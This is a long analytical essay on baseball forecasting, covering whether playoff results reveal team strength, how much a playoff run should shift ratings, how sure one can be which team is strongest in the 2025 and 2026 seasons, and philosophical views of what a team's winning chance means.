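If some teams are better suited to the playoffs than others, the strongest team over a season may not be the strongest in the playoffs, and luck may explain less than it seems to. Silver and Perry took up this idea because of the Oakland Athletics. From 2000 to 2003 Oakland averaged 98 wins on one of the smallest payrolls in baseball, and lost in the first round every year. Its general manager, Billy Beane, said that his methods didn't work in the playoffs, that his job was to get the team there, and that the rest was luck. According to The Hardball Times' *So, Billy, What Does Work In the Playoffs?*, critics of statistical methods took the remark about his methods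 as an admission that such methods don't apply to the playoffs. Oakland was the favourite in all four series by regular-season record, and Silver and Perry put its chance of losing them all at 3.5%.

They scored how well each of the 180 playoff teams from 1972 to 2005 did in the playoffs. A team got three points for qualifying, three for winning a Division Series and four for winning each later round. It also got one point for each game it won and minus one for each game it lost. The maximum was 25, for a champion that won all 11 games. They compared these scores with 26 measures of the teams' regular seasons.

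Winning percentage and preventing runs each had a correlation of .22 with playoff success, while scoring runs had a correlation of .00. Hot finishes in September and records in one-run games made no useful difference. After a regression, which separates the effects of overlapping measures, three factors remained: the pitchers' strikeout rate, the quality of the fielding, and the closer's contribution to winning close games.

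The explanations for the three factors sounded reasonable. Closers pitch a larger share of the innings in October, when more games are close. Silver and Perry note that Mariano Rivera threw 5.1% of the Yankees' innings in the regular seasons from 1996 to 2004 and 10.4% in the playoffs. Strikeouts and good fielding stop strong lineups from stringing hits together. Of the ten teams that ranked best on the three factors, seven won the World Series and two lost it, while none of the worst ten reached it.

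Yet the three factors together explained only about 11% of the variation in playoff success, and Silver and Perry said that luck still mattered most. They wrote that it would be misleading to call the factors a "secret sauce", but in September 2006 Silver used that name at Baseball Prospectus for a ranking of all 30 teams. Of the eight teams then heading for the playoffs, the Minnesota Twins ranked highest and the St. Louis Cardinals lowest. Silver predicted that the Twins would beat the New York Mets in the World Series, and called the Cardinals "a truly poor post-season club." Oakland swept the Twins in the first round, and the Cardinals won the championship.

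One October proves little, but the ranking did no better in the next three. When Baseball Prospectus checked in 2010, the team with the better ranking had won 54% of the series since 2006, and the site retired the idea. Four postseasons contain only 28 series, so 54% means 15 of them. A ranking that picked the winner 60% of the time would have got about 17, and luck moves such a count by two or three, so the ranking could still have had some value. But the only good evidence for it had come from the seasons that Silver and Perry used to find it, so there was no longer a reason to believe in it.

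The 11% figure overstates that evidence. Among 180 teams, a measure that has nothing to do with playoff success will still show a correlation of about .07, positive or negative. Someone who tries 26 such measures, unrelated to one another, and keeps the best three will explain about 6% of the variation by luck alone. The success of the top ten teams isn't an independent check either, because their results helped determine which factors went into the ranking. A fair test needs new seasons, or old ones set aside before the search began.

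The Hardball Times compared 30 statistics in a similar search over the 63 series from 1995 to 2003 and got partly different answers, although the seasons overlapped. Neither the leading closer's saves nor the bullpen's earned run average mattered. Teams with the better record won 28 series and lost 33, while teams that had been caught stealing more often won 36 of 62. The Hardball Times warned that the traits winners shared were not necessarily the reason they won.

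Later, larger searches for traits that predict playoff success have found little. Eno Sarris examined 246 playoff teams in FanGraphs' *What Has Worked in the Postseason*, and the best of his hitting and baserunning statistics explained 1.3% of the variation in their playoff records. In FanGraphs' *Yes, the Playoffs Are Still a Crapshoot*, Dan Szymborski tested about 60 traits on the 950 playoff games from 1995 to 2022. Predictions based on Pythagorean records and home advantage were right 53.6% of the time, and adding bullpen quality gave one more correct prediction about every three years.

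Accounting for how much a team relied on home runs improved the picks most, raising the share that were correct to 57%. The teams that relied on home runs most did better than expected, although fans often blame home-run hitting for playoff defeats. This result deserves the same suspicion as the secret sauce, since Szymborski found it by trying dozens of traits on the games he was explaining. The Twins won 6 playoff games in that period when their records implied 15.4, and luck would seldom produce a gap that large for any of the 30 teams. The Yankees won 14 more than expected, but they played so many games that this is only about two standard deviations.

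### How much a playoff run should change an estimate

At Baseball Prospectus, Silver used the 2005 Chicago White Sox as evidence that playoff results are not purely luck. Their Pythagorean record was only 91–71, but they won 11 of 12 playoff games against good teams and gained 41 Elo points. The previous five champions had gained between 15 and 31.

Silver is right that playoff games are evidence, and an 11–1 run against strong opponents should raise the estimate of a team's strength. But an increase of 41 points, worth about nine wins over a season, is too much.

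One way to estimate the White Sox's strength is to regress their record toward .500. They won 99 games, and adding 70 games of .500 ball gives a winning percentage of .578, or 94 wins over a full season. Their playoff opponents, regressed in the same way, averaged about .552. Against such teams the White Sox should have won about 6.3 of 12 games, and they won 11. Spreading the extra 4.7 wins over 244 games (162 regular-season, 70 added and 12 playoff) raises the estimate by .019, or about three wins per season.

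This calculation assumes that a team's strength stays the same all year. If it drifts, recent games should count for more. With the weekly drift that Lopez and his colleagues estimated for baseball, the best running estimate of a team's strength moves by about .0055 in winning percentage for each unexpected win, which corresponds to a K of 3.8 in Silver's formula. Silver had arrived at "about four" by a different method and from different data, so the two estimates support each other. On this basis, the White Sox's run was worth about four wins.

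| Method | Rise in the White Sox's strength, in wins per season |
|---|---|
| Silver's Elo, with playoff games counting 50% more | 9 |
| Silver's Elo, without the extra weight | 6 |
| Running estimate that allows for drift | 4 |
| Regressed record, constant strength | 3 |

The difference between six wins and four comes mostly from Silver's margin multiplier, which uses real information. The 50% bonus, which raises the increase from six to nine, has no such justification. Even if teams show their full strength in October because they use their best pitchers, that is evidence about the next October, and a rating also has to apply in April. An increase of four to six wins seems about right for one of the most dominant playoff runs on record.

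Winning the championship usually raises the estimate of a team's strength only slightly. A team that goes 11–5 in the playoffs against opponents it should beat 53% of the time has won about two and a half more games than expected, which raises the estimate of its strength by roughly two wins. That is much smaller than the margin of error of about five wins that remains after a full season.

The Atlanta Braves show that a long string of playoff defeats may mean little. They had a net loss of 6 Elo points over 14 playoff appearances from 1991 to 2005. Silver's year-by-year figures at Baseball Prospectus range from a gain of 30 in 1995, when they won their only title of the period, to a loss of 14 in 2000. They lost 40 points in all over the six appearances from 2000 on. But the Braves played about 125 playoff games over the whole period, and luck alone would give their total a standard deviation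 of about 50 points. The net loss of 6 therefore doesn't support the idea that they were chokers, though it can't rule out a small weakness in October. Their single title isn't surprising either. Even a team with a 17% chance every year, the figure that Lopez and his colleagues found for baseball's best team, would win one title or none in 14 tries about 28% of the time.

When two teams are close, though, a playoff run can change which one looks stronger. In 2025 the Brewers won 97 games and the Dodgers 93. Regressing those records toward the mean puts the Brewers at 92 wins and the Dodgers at 89. The Dodgers then went 13–4 in the playoffs, while the Brewers went 3–6. Adding those games, with no playoff bonus, puts the Dodgers at 92 and the Brewers at 91.

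## How sure a model can be about which team is strongest

After the 2025 playoffs, the Dodgers' regressed record was one win better than the Brewers', a gap far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. One team was still the strongest, barring an exact tie, but the probability that it was the Dodgers depends on the evidence a forecaster uses.

The title odds that forecasters usually publish don't show how sure they are about which team is strongest. Even a team that everybody knew to be the strongest might win the title only one year in five, so a forecaster who gives a team a 20% chance of the title could be almost sure that it is the strongest or have very little idea.

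### Two teams

An analyst can find the probability that a team is strongest from an estimate of each team's strength and its margin of error. The analyst draws one possible strength for each team from its range, notes which team comes first, and repeats this many thousands of times. A team that comes first in 30% of the draws has a 30% chance of being the strongest.

Suppose one team finished 100–62 and another 95–67. Adding 70 games of .500 ball to each record gives estimated strengths of .582 and .560, each with an error of about .033. The difference is .022, with an error of .033 × √2 = .046 because both estimates can be wrong. The first team is therefore ahead by a little under half a standard deviation. On a bell curve, that gives it a 68% chance of being the stronger team.

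The same sum works for any gap in the final standings:

| Gap in wins after 162 games | Chance that the team with the better record is stronger |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54% |
| 3 | 61% |
| 5 | 68% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 18 | 95% |

A team has to finish about 18 games ahead of another before we can be 95% sure from their records alone that it was better. Runs are better evidence than wins, but using them would only cut the error in estimating each team's strength from about 5.3 wins to about 4.4.

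### Thirty teams

In 2025 the Brewers won 97 games. By this method they had a 54% chance of being stronger than the Phillies (96 wins), a 65% chance of being stronger than the Dodgers (93) and a 74% chance of being stronger than the Mariners (90). But they had only a 21% chance of being stronger than all 29 other teams at once, because in most draws at least one of the teams close behind them gets a high number.

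The 18 teams that won 83 games or fewer have less than a 3% chance between them of being the strongest, so the leader's chance depends mainly on how many teams finished just behind it. In 2025, many did. Michigan Public's *The MLB postseason begins Tuesday* (2025) notes that no full season since 2013 had produced a leader with so few wins. The leader's 21% chance is below the 30% or so that simulations give the team with the best record in a typical season.

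### What statisticians say about ranks

Statisticians have studied the same problem in rankings of countries and neighbourhoods. These rankings are based on estimates, so the ranks are uncertain. In *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighbourhoods*, Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2024) show how to build a confidence set for a rank, a range of positions that contains the true rank in, say, 95% of samples.

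Comparing a team with every other team and counting the clear differences gives a range for its rank. If two of the other 29 teams are clearly stronger and five are clearly weaker, the team ranks somewhere between 3rd and 25th. The standard for a clear difference has to be stricter than in a single comparison, because any of the 29 comparisons could be wrong. *Uncertainty quantification in the Bradley-Terry-Luce model* (2021) works out this method for ratings of the Bradley-Terry type and explains that an interval for one team's rank requires intervals for all the teams' strengths.

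The simplest strict method allows each comparison a 1-in-580 chance of error, which keeps the total risk below 5%. In baseball, this means two teams must finish about 26 wins apart before we can conclude that one is stronger. Only four teams (the Twins, Nationals, White Sox and Rockies) finished that far behind the 2025 Brewers. So from their record alone, we can be 95% confident only that the Brewers were somewhere between the strongest and the 26th-strongest team. More refined methods would narrow the range a little.

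This sounds much more pessimistic than a 21% chance of being first because the two figures measure different things. The confidence set has to hold however the teams' true strengths are arranged, including implausible arrangements. The 21% estimate also takes into account that most teams are close to average, which makes it very unlikely that a 97-win team was really 26th. The 21% is more useful to someone who wants to know which team was strongest.

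Ranks are usually least certain in the middle. *csranks* (2024), which describes software for the method, ranks developed countries by their pupils' 2018 PISA mathematics scores. The United Kingdom's true rank could be anywhere from 7th to 23rd, while the sets of plausible ranks for Mexico and Chile, near the bottom, contain only two positions each. In baseball in 2025, the weakest team was easier to identify than the strongest. The Rockies won 43 games, 17 fewer than any other team, and the probability that they were the weakest was above 90%.

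Mogstad and colleagues also found that the countries ranked best and worst in reading, mathematics and science stayed much the same after they allowed for uncertainty. Their ranking of American areas by social mobility was fairly precise for the 50 most populous, but much less informative when they included every area or used smaller ones. A longer list has more places with similar values, and its estimates are often noisier.

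*Ranking Inferences Based on the Top Choice of Multiway Comparisons* (2022) also addresses how large a group must be to include the best team with a given level of confidence. Using the probabilities from records, reaching 95% confidence for 2025 takes 11 teams. That is more than a third of the league, and it leaves out one of the 12 playoff teams.

*Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets* (2025) applies the idea to sport. It ranks teams from goal differences, allowing for the opponent, where each match was played and occasional lopsided scores. The method is meant to be reliable even without a very large number of matches. But it assumes that each team's ability stays the same for the whole period, while trades, injuries and other changes during the season explain much of the disagreement between forecasters in the last two years.

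### The 2025 season

On September 23, 2025, with less than a week left in the regular season, forecasters disagreed about nearly every contender's chance of winning the World Series. In *Do We Have Any Idea Who's Going to Win the World Series?*, Paine (2025) listed his own odds next to those of FanGraphs. The table adds each team's final record and the chance, implied by that record, that it was the strongest team.

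| Team | Final record | Chance of being strongest, from record alone | Title odds, Paine's Elo | Title odds, FanGraphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milwaukee Brewers | 97–65 | 21% | 20% | 7% |
| Philadelphia Phillies | 96–66 | 18% | 15% | 10% |
| New York Yankees | 94–68 | 12% | 11% | 14% |
| Toronto Blue Jays | 94–68 | 12% | 9% | 11% |
| Los Angeles Dodgers | 93–69 | 9% | 9% | 14% |
| Seattle Mariners | 90–72 | 4% | 13% | 22% |

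The odds on two betting sites were different again. Polymarket, where people trade on the outcome of events, had the Phillies and Dodgers both at 17%, while the bookmaker FanDuel had the Phillies as favourites.

Paine's odds mostly follow the standings, because an Elo rating is built from results. FanGraphs starts from the players. It averages two projection systems, ZiPS and Steamer, for every player, combines the players into teams, and simulates the rest of the season 20,000 times (*The 2025 Playoff Odds Are Here!*, 2025). A team of modest players who have won a lot of games gets much better odds from Paine than from FanGraphs.

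The gap was larger than it looks because the Brewers had almost secured a bye and the Dodgers were very unlikely to get one. A team with a bye needs about a 46% chance of winning each game to have title odds of 7%, while a team without one needs about 56% to reach 14%. FanGraphs was therefore treating the Dodgers as clear favourites in a typical playoff game and the Brewers as slight underdogs. Paine's odds imply about 54% for the Brewers and 52% or 53% for the Dodgers. The two sources were about eight percentage points apart on the Brewers, or 13 wins over a season.

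Injuries account for some of this. The Brewers' Brandon Woodruff had just strained a muscle near his shoulder and would miss the Division Series, while most of the Dodgers' starting pitchers were finally healthy, according to FanGraphs' rankings that week. Unlike Elo ratings, projections can account for such news at once. But the Dodgers' relievers had the sixth-worst earned run average in baseball that month.

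Elo ratings can also change too quickly. The Dodgers were seventh in FanGraphs' own Elo table that week, at 1531. They won five of their last six games, and by the start of the playoffs FanGraphs had them at 1563, ahead of the Mariners. On the scale FanGraphs uses for its spring projections, that 32-point rise is the ten-win difference between an average team and a 91-win team, and six games are nowhere near enough evidence for a change that large.

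The Dodgers won the title, which Polymarket had made almost twice as likely as Paine had. That is a small point in Polymarket's favour.

### Toronto against Los Angeles

Forecasters disagreed again before the World Series. Jeffrey Rosenthal, a statistician at the University of Toronto, gave the Blue Jays a 52.46% chance in a television interview, then discovered that nearly everyone else strongly favoured the Dodgers. In *The Blue Jays Lost* (2025), he recalls that most forecasters and gambling sites gave the Dodgers well over 70%. The figures published at the time were mostly a little lower. FanGraphs' *The Jays Are Facing Peak Dodgers* gives three of those below, and Just Baseball's *2025 World Series Betting Preview* (2025) gives the two highest, from the projection systems ATC and The Bat X.

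| Forecast | Dodgers' chance of the title | Average chance in each game |
|---|---|---|
| Rosenthal | 48% | 49% |
| ZiPS | 60% | 55% |
| FanGraphs playoff odds | 66% | 58% |
| Opening betting line | 68% | 59% |
| ATC | 76% | 63% |
| The Bat X | 79% | 64% |

Rosenthal used the teams' regular-season records, 94–68 and 93–69, and home advantage, but not individual players, injuries or the choice of pitchers. One can work out his assumptions from the updates he published during the series. He gave the Blue Jays a 56.8% chance before the seventh game, which was in Toronto, and his figure before the fifth game implies about 43.5% for a game in Los Angeles. These average almost exactly 50%, so nearly all of Toronto's edge came from having four possible home games to the Dodgers' three, rather than from its extra win. Rosenthal's home advantage was nearly seven percentage points, while Lopez and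 colleagues put it at about four in baseball.

The highest forecasts are hard to believe too. If Toronto was as strong as its record regressed toward the mean, a 64% chance of winning each game would mean the Dodgers were as good as a 112-win team. A healthy rotation and extra days off would make them better than a 93-win team, which was their record, but probably not by that much.

Paine's forecast was more cautious about the Dodgers than the betting markets were because, he explained, his ratings still reflected much of their merely good regular season. Whether that was a fault depends on why the season was merely good. If the Dodgers won only 93 games because of injuries to pitchers who were now back, their record was out of date. If the same players had played worse than expected, the record was useful evidence against the projections.

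After the Dodgers won in seven games, Rosenthal wrote that such a close series showed his forecast to have been pretty accurate. The result is much weaker evidence than he suggested, because it was about equally likely under very different forecasts. The probability that the Dodgers win in exactly seven games is about 16% if the teams are equal, 17% if the Dodgers have a 58% chance in each game, and 16% if they have a 64% chance. But Rosenthal was right that he hadn't picked the wrong winner, because 52% is very nearly an even chance.

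### The 2026 season

The Dodgers were the favourites before the 2026 season. In February, FanGraphs projected 100 wins for them and 83 for the Brewers, who were 12th on its list with a 42.6% chance of reaching the playoffs. By Opening Day, PECOTA projected 104 wins for the Dodgers and FanGraphs had lowered its projection to 96, according to theScore (2026). Heavy's *Popular MLB Analytics Site Gives Dodgers Baffling World Series Chances* reports that FanGraphs gave them a 28.4% chance of winning the title, compared with 10.2% for the next most likely team.

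By the middle of August the Brewers had the best record in baseball, two games ahead, and had just won three of four in Los Angeles. MLB.com's voters still ranked the Dodgers first, and *Top 2 in Power Rankings may not look like this for long* asked Brewers fans for patience. Two weeks later Milwaukee led FanGraphs' Elo table, and the Dodgers were seventh after Atlanta swept them. Shohei Ohtani, the Dodgers' biggest star, had missed a pitching start with a sore knee and was hitting badly.

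theScore's *MLB Power Rankings* (2026) had the Brewers at 85–52 with 177 more runs scored than allowed. At ten runs to a win, that run difference corresponds to an 86–51 record, so the Brewers' record did not come from winning an unusual number of close games. But in September FanGraphs, using player projections, still gave the Dodgers a 28.6% chance of the title, almost the same as in spring. One FanGraphs table therefore had the Dodgers seventh, while another had them as favourites by a wide margin.

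Bookmakers agreed with the projections. The Brewers finished 103–59 and the Dodgers 100–62, and both earned byes. 95.3 The Score's *Playoff odds* (2026) lists the odds on September 27. A $100 bet on the Dodgers would have won $200 at DraftKings and $230 at FanDuel, while the same bet on the Brewers would have won $600 and $500, respectively. Once the bookmaker's share is removed, the Dodgers' chance was 27% to 30% and the Brewers' 13% to 15%. Some of the gap arose because the Brewers had a harder path, which would probably include the Dodgers. Most of it must reflect a belief that the Dodgers were stronger.

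They had reason to believe it, because the Dodgers had traded for Tarik Skubal, who had twice been voted the American League's best pitcher. He had spent the first four months of the season with Detroit, so the Dodgers' record before the trade did not measure how well they would play with him.

The table gives three estimates of the probability that the Brewers were the stronger team at the end of the regular season. The first regresses both teams' records towards .500, as before. The second regresses them towards FanGraphs' February projections. If such projections have an error of about five wins in a team's true strength, as the betting line seems to have had in 2006, each projection should count as much as 260 games.

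| Evidence | Brewers' strength, in wins | Dodgers' strength, in wins | Chance that the Brewers were stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records, regressed towards .500 | 96 | 94 | 61% |
| Records, pulled towards projections | 91 | 100 | 5% |
| The same, with the Brewers' projection raised by ten wins | 97 | 100 | 29% |

The third row needs explaining. According to figures in a reader's comment under FanGraphs' spring rankings, the Brewers beat their preseason projections in eight of the nine full seasons from 2016 to 2025, and averaged almost ten wins above projection over all nine. If a projection typically misses by about eight wins, luck gives a nine-year average a standard deviation of less than three wins. An average of almost ten is therefore very unlikely to be luck, even for the most extreme of 30 teams. The projections were probably missing something about how the Brewers find and use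 players.

A correction like this can go wrong. FanGraphs' *Six Takeaways From Our Playoff Odds Release* reports that its forecasts for the Cleveland Guardians were about six wins a year too low for five years, but accurate for the five years before that. A forecaster who adjusts for every such run will sometimes be correcting for luck. Milwaukee's surplus is larger and has lasted longer, so some correction seems justified, and the third row is probably the closest of the three to the truth. It makes the Dodgers more likely than not to have been the stronger team, but with a lower probability than the projections alone give.

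Milwaukee won the first two games of the National League Championship Series, and by October 13 the Brewers had replaced the Dodgers as title favourites, as Sports Illustrated's *2026 World Series Odds* (2026) reported. They completed the sweep two days later. The Brewers had about a 3% chance of winning four in a row if their chance in each game was 42%, the bookmakers' figure, and about 9% if it was 54%, the Elo table's figure. The sweep was therefore nearly three times as likely under the Elo table's figure. Adding the whole postseason to the third row of the table lowers the chance that the Dodgers were stronger from 71% to a little under 60%.

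The World Series between the Brewers and the Tampa Bay Rays (98–64) caused much less argument. *World Series* (Forget, 2026) reports that FanGraphs gave the Brewers a 57.3% chance of winning, and regressed records with home advantage give about 56%. The two methods agree because the Brewers had won five more games than the Rays, the same gap FanGraphs had projected in February. The Brewers won the Series 4–1 on October 28 (Brandon Sun, *Brewers win first World Series*, 2026).

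The next day bookmakers made the Dodgers favourites for 2027, even though Milwaukee had won more games than Los Angeles, beaten them four times in a row and taken the championship. According to Milwaukee Sun's *Cold Brew?*, a $100 bet at FanDuel would win $360 on the Dodgers and $600 on the Brewers. One October should change an estimate of a team's strength by only a few wins, and the 2027 odds also reflect what the Dodgers can spend over the winter.

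### When the top two are nearly equal

The two strongest teams are often close in strength. If team strengths follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 9.7 wins, the best of 30 teams is on average about four wins better than the second best, and in roughly one season in five the gap is one win or less.

Nobody could tell from results which of two teams is better if their strengths differ by only one win a season. That gap is 0.6 percentage points in the chance of winning each game. For a 95% chance that the better team has the better record, each team would have to play about 35,000 games against the same opponents, or nearly 220 seasons, with no change in either team.

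When two teams are this close, a single injury may change which one is stronger from one day to the next. Suppose a starting pitcher allows half a run per game less than his replacement would. Over 30 starts he saves 15 runs, which is worth one and a half wins, so if he gets hurt, a team that was ahead by one win is no longer ahead.

Picking the wrong team matters least when two teams are so close that they are hard to tell apart. A bettor or general manager who picks the wrong one of two teams a win apart gives up 0.6 percentage points of win probability per game. A fan who wants to know which team deserves to be called the best may find this unsatisfying, since only one team can be the best, however small the margin.

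One could instead identify a leading group, as FanGraphs does when it sorts teams into tiers. In late August 2026 it had the Brewers alone in the top tier and six teams in the next. But the cutoff for a group can be arbitrary. The twelve best records in 2025 were 97, 96, 94, 94, 93, 92, 90, 90, 89, 88, 87 and 87 wins. No team is more than two wins behind the one above it, so there is no natural cutoff before 87, but few people would call a 97-win team and an 87-win team equals. Based on their records, the 97-win Brewers had an 82% chance of being stronger than either 87-win team, but only a 54% chance of being stronger than the 96-win Phillies.

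## Is team strength a fact or a feature of the model?

To say that the 2025 Brewers had a 54% chance of being stronger than the Phillies is to take for granted that one of the two teams really was stronger. People who use models to look for the best team rely on an argument with four premises:

1. Each team has a definite chance of beating an average opponent.
2. We can fix the conditions (roster, date, ballpark) under which it has that chance.
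3. The chances have an order, from greatest to least.
4. Results and statistics let us estimate them.

If all four premises are true, a good enough model could find the strongest team. The third premise mostly holds despite intransitive matchups, and margins of error of about five wins limit the fourth. Data from more games would do less to settle the first two, because they concern what the chance is and whose chance it is.

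### What a 60% chance could be

Suppose a forecaster gives a team a 60% chance of winning tonight. Observers will see only whether the team wins or loses, not the probability itself.

On one view, held by the philosopher Karl Popper, the chance is a physical tendency. A loaded die tends to land on six because of how its weight is distributed, and a team tends to win because of its players' arms, eyes and legs. The tendency exists whether or not anyone has measured it. A closely related view treats the chance as a frequency, so that if the teams could replay tonight's game 10,000 times, this team would win about 6,000 of them. Forecasters often talk this way, and many run thousands of simulated seasons. But a simulation replays the model, so its frequencies depend on the chances the forecaster put in.

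If chances are physical tendencies, luck limits how accurate a forecast can be. Birnbaum (2014), in *Accurate prediction and the speed of light*, puts the limit at 6.4 wins a season, even for someone who knows everything about a team's talent, including its future injuries. Some commenters at FiveThirtyEight disagreed, and one argued that a forecaster with enough information would get every team exactly right.

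Birnbaum and the commenters are assuming different amounts of information. For someone who knows how strong the teams are but nothing about how each game will go, the lowest possible standard deviation is 6.4 wins. It would fall to 5.8 wins for someone who could be 70% sure of the winner of every game, and to 3.8 for someone who could be 90% sure. In practice Birnbaum's figure is close to right, because Lopez and his colleagues found that bookmakers rarely give even the best team a 70% chance. In principle the commenters have a point. If physics fixes the path of every ball, then replaying the game from exactly the same starting point would give the same winner all 10,000 times. To get 6,000 wins, we have to choose something to vary between replays.

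The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti held that a probability summarizes somebody's information. On his view, a fan who gives a team a 60% chance of winning is saying that she would pay up to 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the team wins. He thought the only fact she could be right or wrong about was the result.

This seems to leave no room for strength, but de Finetti showed how to recover it. Suppose that a fan is about to watch a team play two games and gives these probabilities:

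| First game | Second game | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Win | Win | 26% |
| Win | Loss | 24% |
| Loss | Win | 24% |
| Loss | Loss | 26% |

The fan thinks that a win followed by a loss is just as likely as a loss followed by a win. De Finetti called games "exchangeable" when a person's probabilities depend only on the number of wins, not their order. She can still learn from results. Before the first game, she gives the team a 50% chance of winning the second. If it wins the first, she raises that to 26 ÷ 50 = 52%.

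Someone who believes that the team has a fixed strength of either 60% or 40%, and thinks the two equally likely, would give the same four numbers. For example, that person would give two wins a probability of ½ × 0.36 + ½ × 0.16 = 0.26. De Finetti proved that anyone who treats a run of games with no fixed end as exchangeable will bet exactly like a believer in a fixed but unknown chance. So a forecaster can estimate a team's strength and regress it to the mean without believing that strength exists outside people's heads. To that forecaster, when a team starts 15–10, the regressed estimate of .526 is the fair price, in dollars, of a bet that pays $1 if the team wins its next game against an average opponent.

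A sceptic can go further and say that the results are the only facts. The 2025 Dodgers won 93 games and lost 69. On this view, a strength of .552 describes nothing real, because nobody can replay those games, just as no actual family has 1.9 children. The view has the advantage of relying only on things anyone can check. But if a team's record were all there was to know about its quality, the natural forecast would be that the record will continue, and in 2007 that forecast did worse than giving every team 81 wins.

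The sceptic can consistently reply that a regressed record is a more useful summary of the results, but still only a summary. The sceptic is then ranking teams by something other than their results, which is all that a model of strength needs. The sceptic, de Finetti and Popper could all publish the same ratings and disagree about whether to call them facts.

### One team, several chances

Anyone who wants a single number faces a harder problem. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, the philosopher Alan Hájek explains that we can classify the same event in different ways, and that its probability can change with the classification. Tonight's game is a game played by the Dodgers, but it is also one they play with Yoshinobu Yamamoto pitching, and perhaps one they play with everybody healthy. The Dodgers' chance of winning is different under each description.

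Philosophers usually treat this as a problem for the frequency view, and many consider it fatal. Hájek argues that the rival accounts have versions of it too. In baseball, someone who believes in imagined replays has to say whether a pitcher with a sore shoulder is sore in all of them. Someone who believes in tendencies has to say whether the tendency belongs to the club, the roster or tonight's nine players. A follower of de Finetti has to decide which past games to treat as exchangeable with tonight's, and a game in May with half the starting pitchers injured is a poor match for one in October with all of them back.

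Hans Reichenbach, who discussed the problem in the first half of the twentieth century, advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. But narrower classes contain fewer games, which makes their statistics less reliable. Luck gives a winning percentage a standard deviation of about four percentage points over a full season, but about nine over the 30 games that Yamamoto started in 2025. If the description is complete enough, the class contains only tonight's game, which has no result yet.

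Projection systems avoid this problem because a forecaster can add up the projections for any combination of players, including one that has never played together. The forecaster can then estimate how strong a team would be with everyone healthy, even if it has had injured players for most of the year. But that estimate depends heavily on the model, because there are few or no games to check it against.

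Hájek's solution is to treat conditional probability as basic. On his account, the Dodgers have a chance of winning only given a particular description. A 55% chance for the Dodgers in general and a 64% chance for the healthy Dodgers therefore don't conflict. Defining strength as a chance of winning under stated conditions avoids the conflict in the same way. Hájek accepts that a practical problem remains, because a person deciding what to believe or how to bet still has to choose a description.

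### Which Dodgers?

For most teams in most years the choice makes little difference. For the 2025 Dodgers it made a great deal. These are four ways of describing how good they were:

| Description | Wins per 162 games |
|---|---|
| Record, regressed towards .500 | 89 |
| Record | 93 |
| Pythagorean record | 95 |
| October roster, projected by ZiPS | 104 |

The last figure comes from Dan Szymborski of FanGraphs, who built the ZiPS projection system. By the usual log5 formula, a 104-win team would beat an 89-win team about 59% of the time, so the October Dodgers would have been clear favourites against a team as good as their regressed record implied.

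Most of the difference was in the pitching. According to MLB.com's *Dominant Dodgers rotation at full strength for World Series* (2025), the team used 17 starting pitchers during the season. Yamamoto, Tyler Glasnow, Blake Snell and Shohei Ohtani made 73 of the 162 starts and threw about a quarter of the innings. Before the World Series, the same four had started all ten of the Dodgers' playoff games and thrown about 70% of the innings.

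The batting order mattered too. Szymborski put all 152 batting orders that the Dodgers had used that year through a simulator. The best would score 5.5 runs a game and the worst 4.4, a gap worth 18 wins over a season. The order for the first two games of the World Series was within 0.04 runs of the best. Compared with the middle one on the list, it was worth about four wins a season. (The list counts each order once, however often the manager used it, so this is rough.)

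Paine (2025), in *The Dodgers Just Became MLB's First NBA-Style Champion*, compared the Dodgers with every other champion since 1969. He gave each player a preseason quality rating, then averaged each team's ratings twice, weighting them first by regular-season playing time and then by playoff playing time. Because the ratings stayed the same, any gap between the two averages came from changes in playing time. No other champion had a gap as large as the Dodgers'.

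The playoff results fit the higher figure better. The Dodgers went 13–4, which was about four times as likely for a 104-win team as for an 89-win team against the same opponents. That is moderate evidence that the team really was stronger in October, not just in the projections, though the ZiPS figure could still be several wins too high.

The description can also change how teams rank. In FanGraphs' *Which Teams Are Best Equipped for the Playoffs?* (September 2024), Szymborski projected every team twice from the same roster on the same day. One projection used normal playing time, while the other gave more of it to the best healthy players, especially the best starting pitchers, as managers do in the playoffs.

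| Team | Normal playing time | Playoff playing time |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles Dodgers | .560 | .586 |
| New York Yankees | .554 | .576 |
| Minnesota Twins | .544 | .527 |
| Cleveland Guardians | .542 | .516 |
| Detroit Tigers | .521 | .529 |
| Atlanta Braves | .519 | .534 |

Cleveland was nearly four wins a season better than Atlanta with normal playing time, but three wins worse with playoff playing time. Cleveland's advantage was its depth, while Atlanta could mostly use its three best starters in the playoffs.

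So the second premise is true in a weaker form than the argument needs. We can fix the conditions in more than one reasonable way, and the choice often depends on our purpose rather than on the model. Someone betting on the World Series wants the playoff version. To judge which team was strongest over all of 2025, we need to count the injuries, and also the depth that helped the Dodgers win 93 games despite them. Paine already keeps separate regular-season and playoff Elo ratings for basketball, because star players often rest before the playoffs, and he suggests that baseball's richest teams may now need the same.

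"Fully healthy" is the most tempting description of a team and the easiest to misuse. Nearly every team looks better when nobody is hurt. A fan who ranks a healthy version of his own team against the actual versions of the other 29 has changed the conditions for only one team. A fair ranking would assume that every team is healthy.

In 2024 the Dodgers and Yankees came first and second under both descriptions, so the choice of conditions didn't affect which team was best. It easily can when the leaders are only a win or two apart.

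### How well models predict single games

A model's accuracy seems the obvious evidence that its probabilities reflect something outside the model. The simplest measure of accuracy is the share of winners it picks. *Assessing win strength in MLB win prediction models* (Allen and Savala, 2025) found that always picking the home team from 2016 to 2019 would have been right 53.15% of the time. FiveThirtyEight's forecasts, which accounted for ratings, pitchers, rest and travel, were right 56.96% of the time, or about four more correct picks in every hundred games.

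The Brier score accounts for a forecaster's confidence, which a count of correct picks ignores. It squares the difference between the stated chance and the result, with a win as 1 and a loss as 0, and averages the squares over all games. Lower scores are better. For a team given a 60% chance, the squared difference is 0.16 if it wins and 0.36 if it loses. Always saying 50% gives a score of exactly 0.25 (University of Virginia Library, *A Brief on Brier Scores*).

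FanGraphs once tested its playoff odds by the average size of the error, without squaring it, and later called that a poor choice. Under that rule, a forecaster who believes a team has a 60% chance gets the best expected score by saying 100%. The same forecaster does best by saying 60% under the Brier score, which squares the error.

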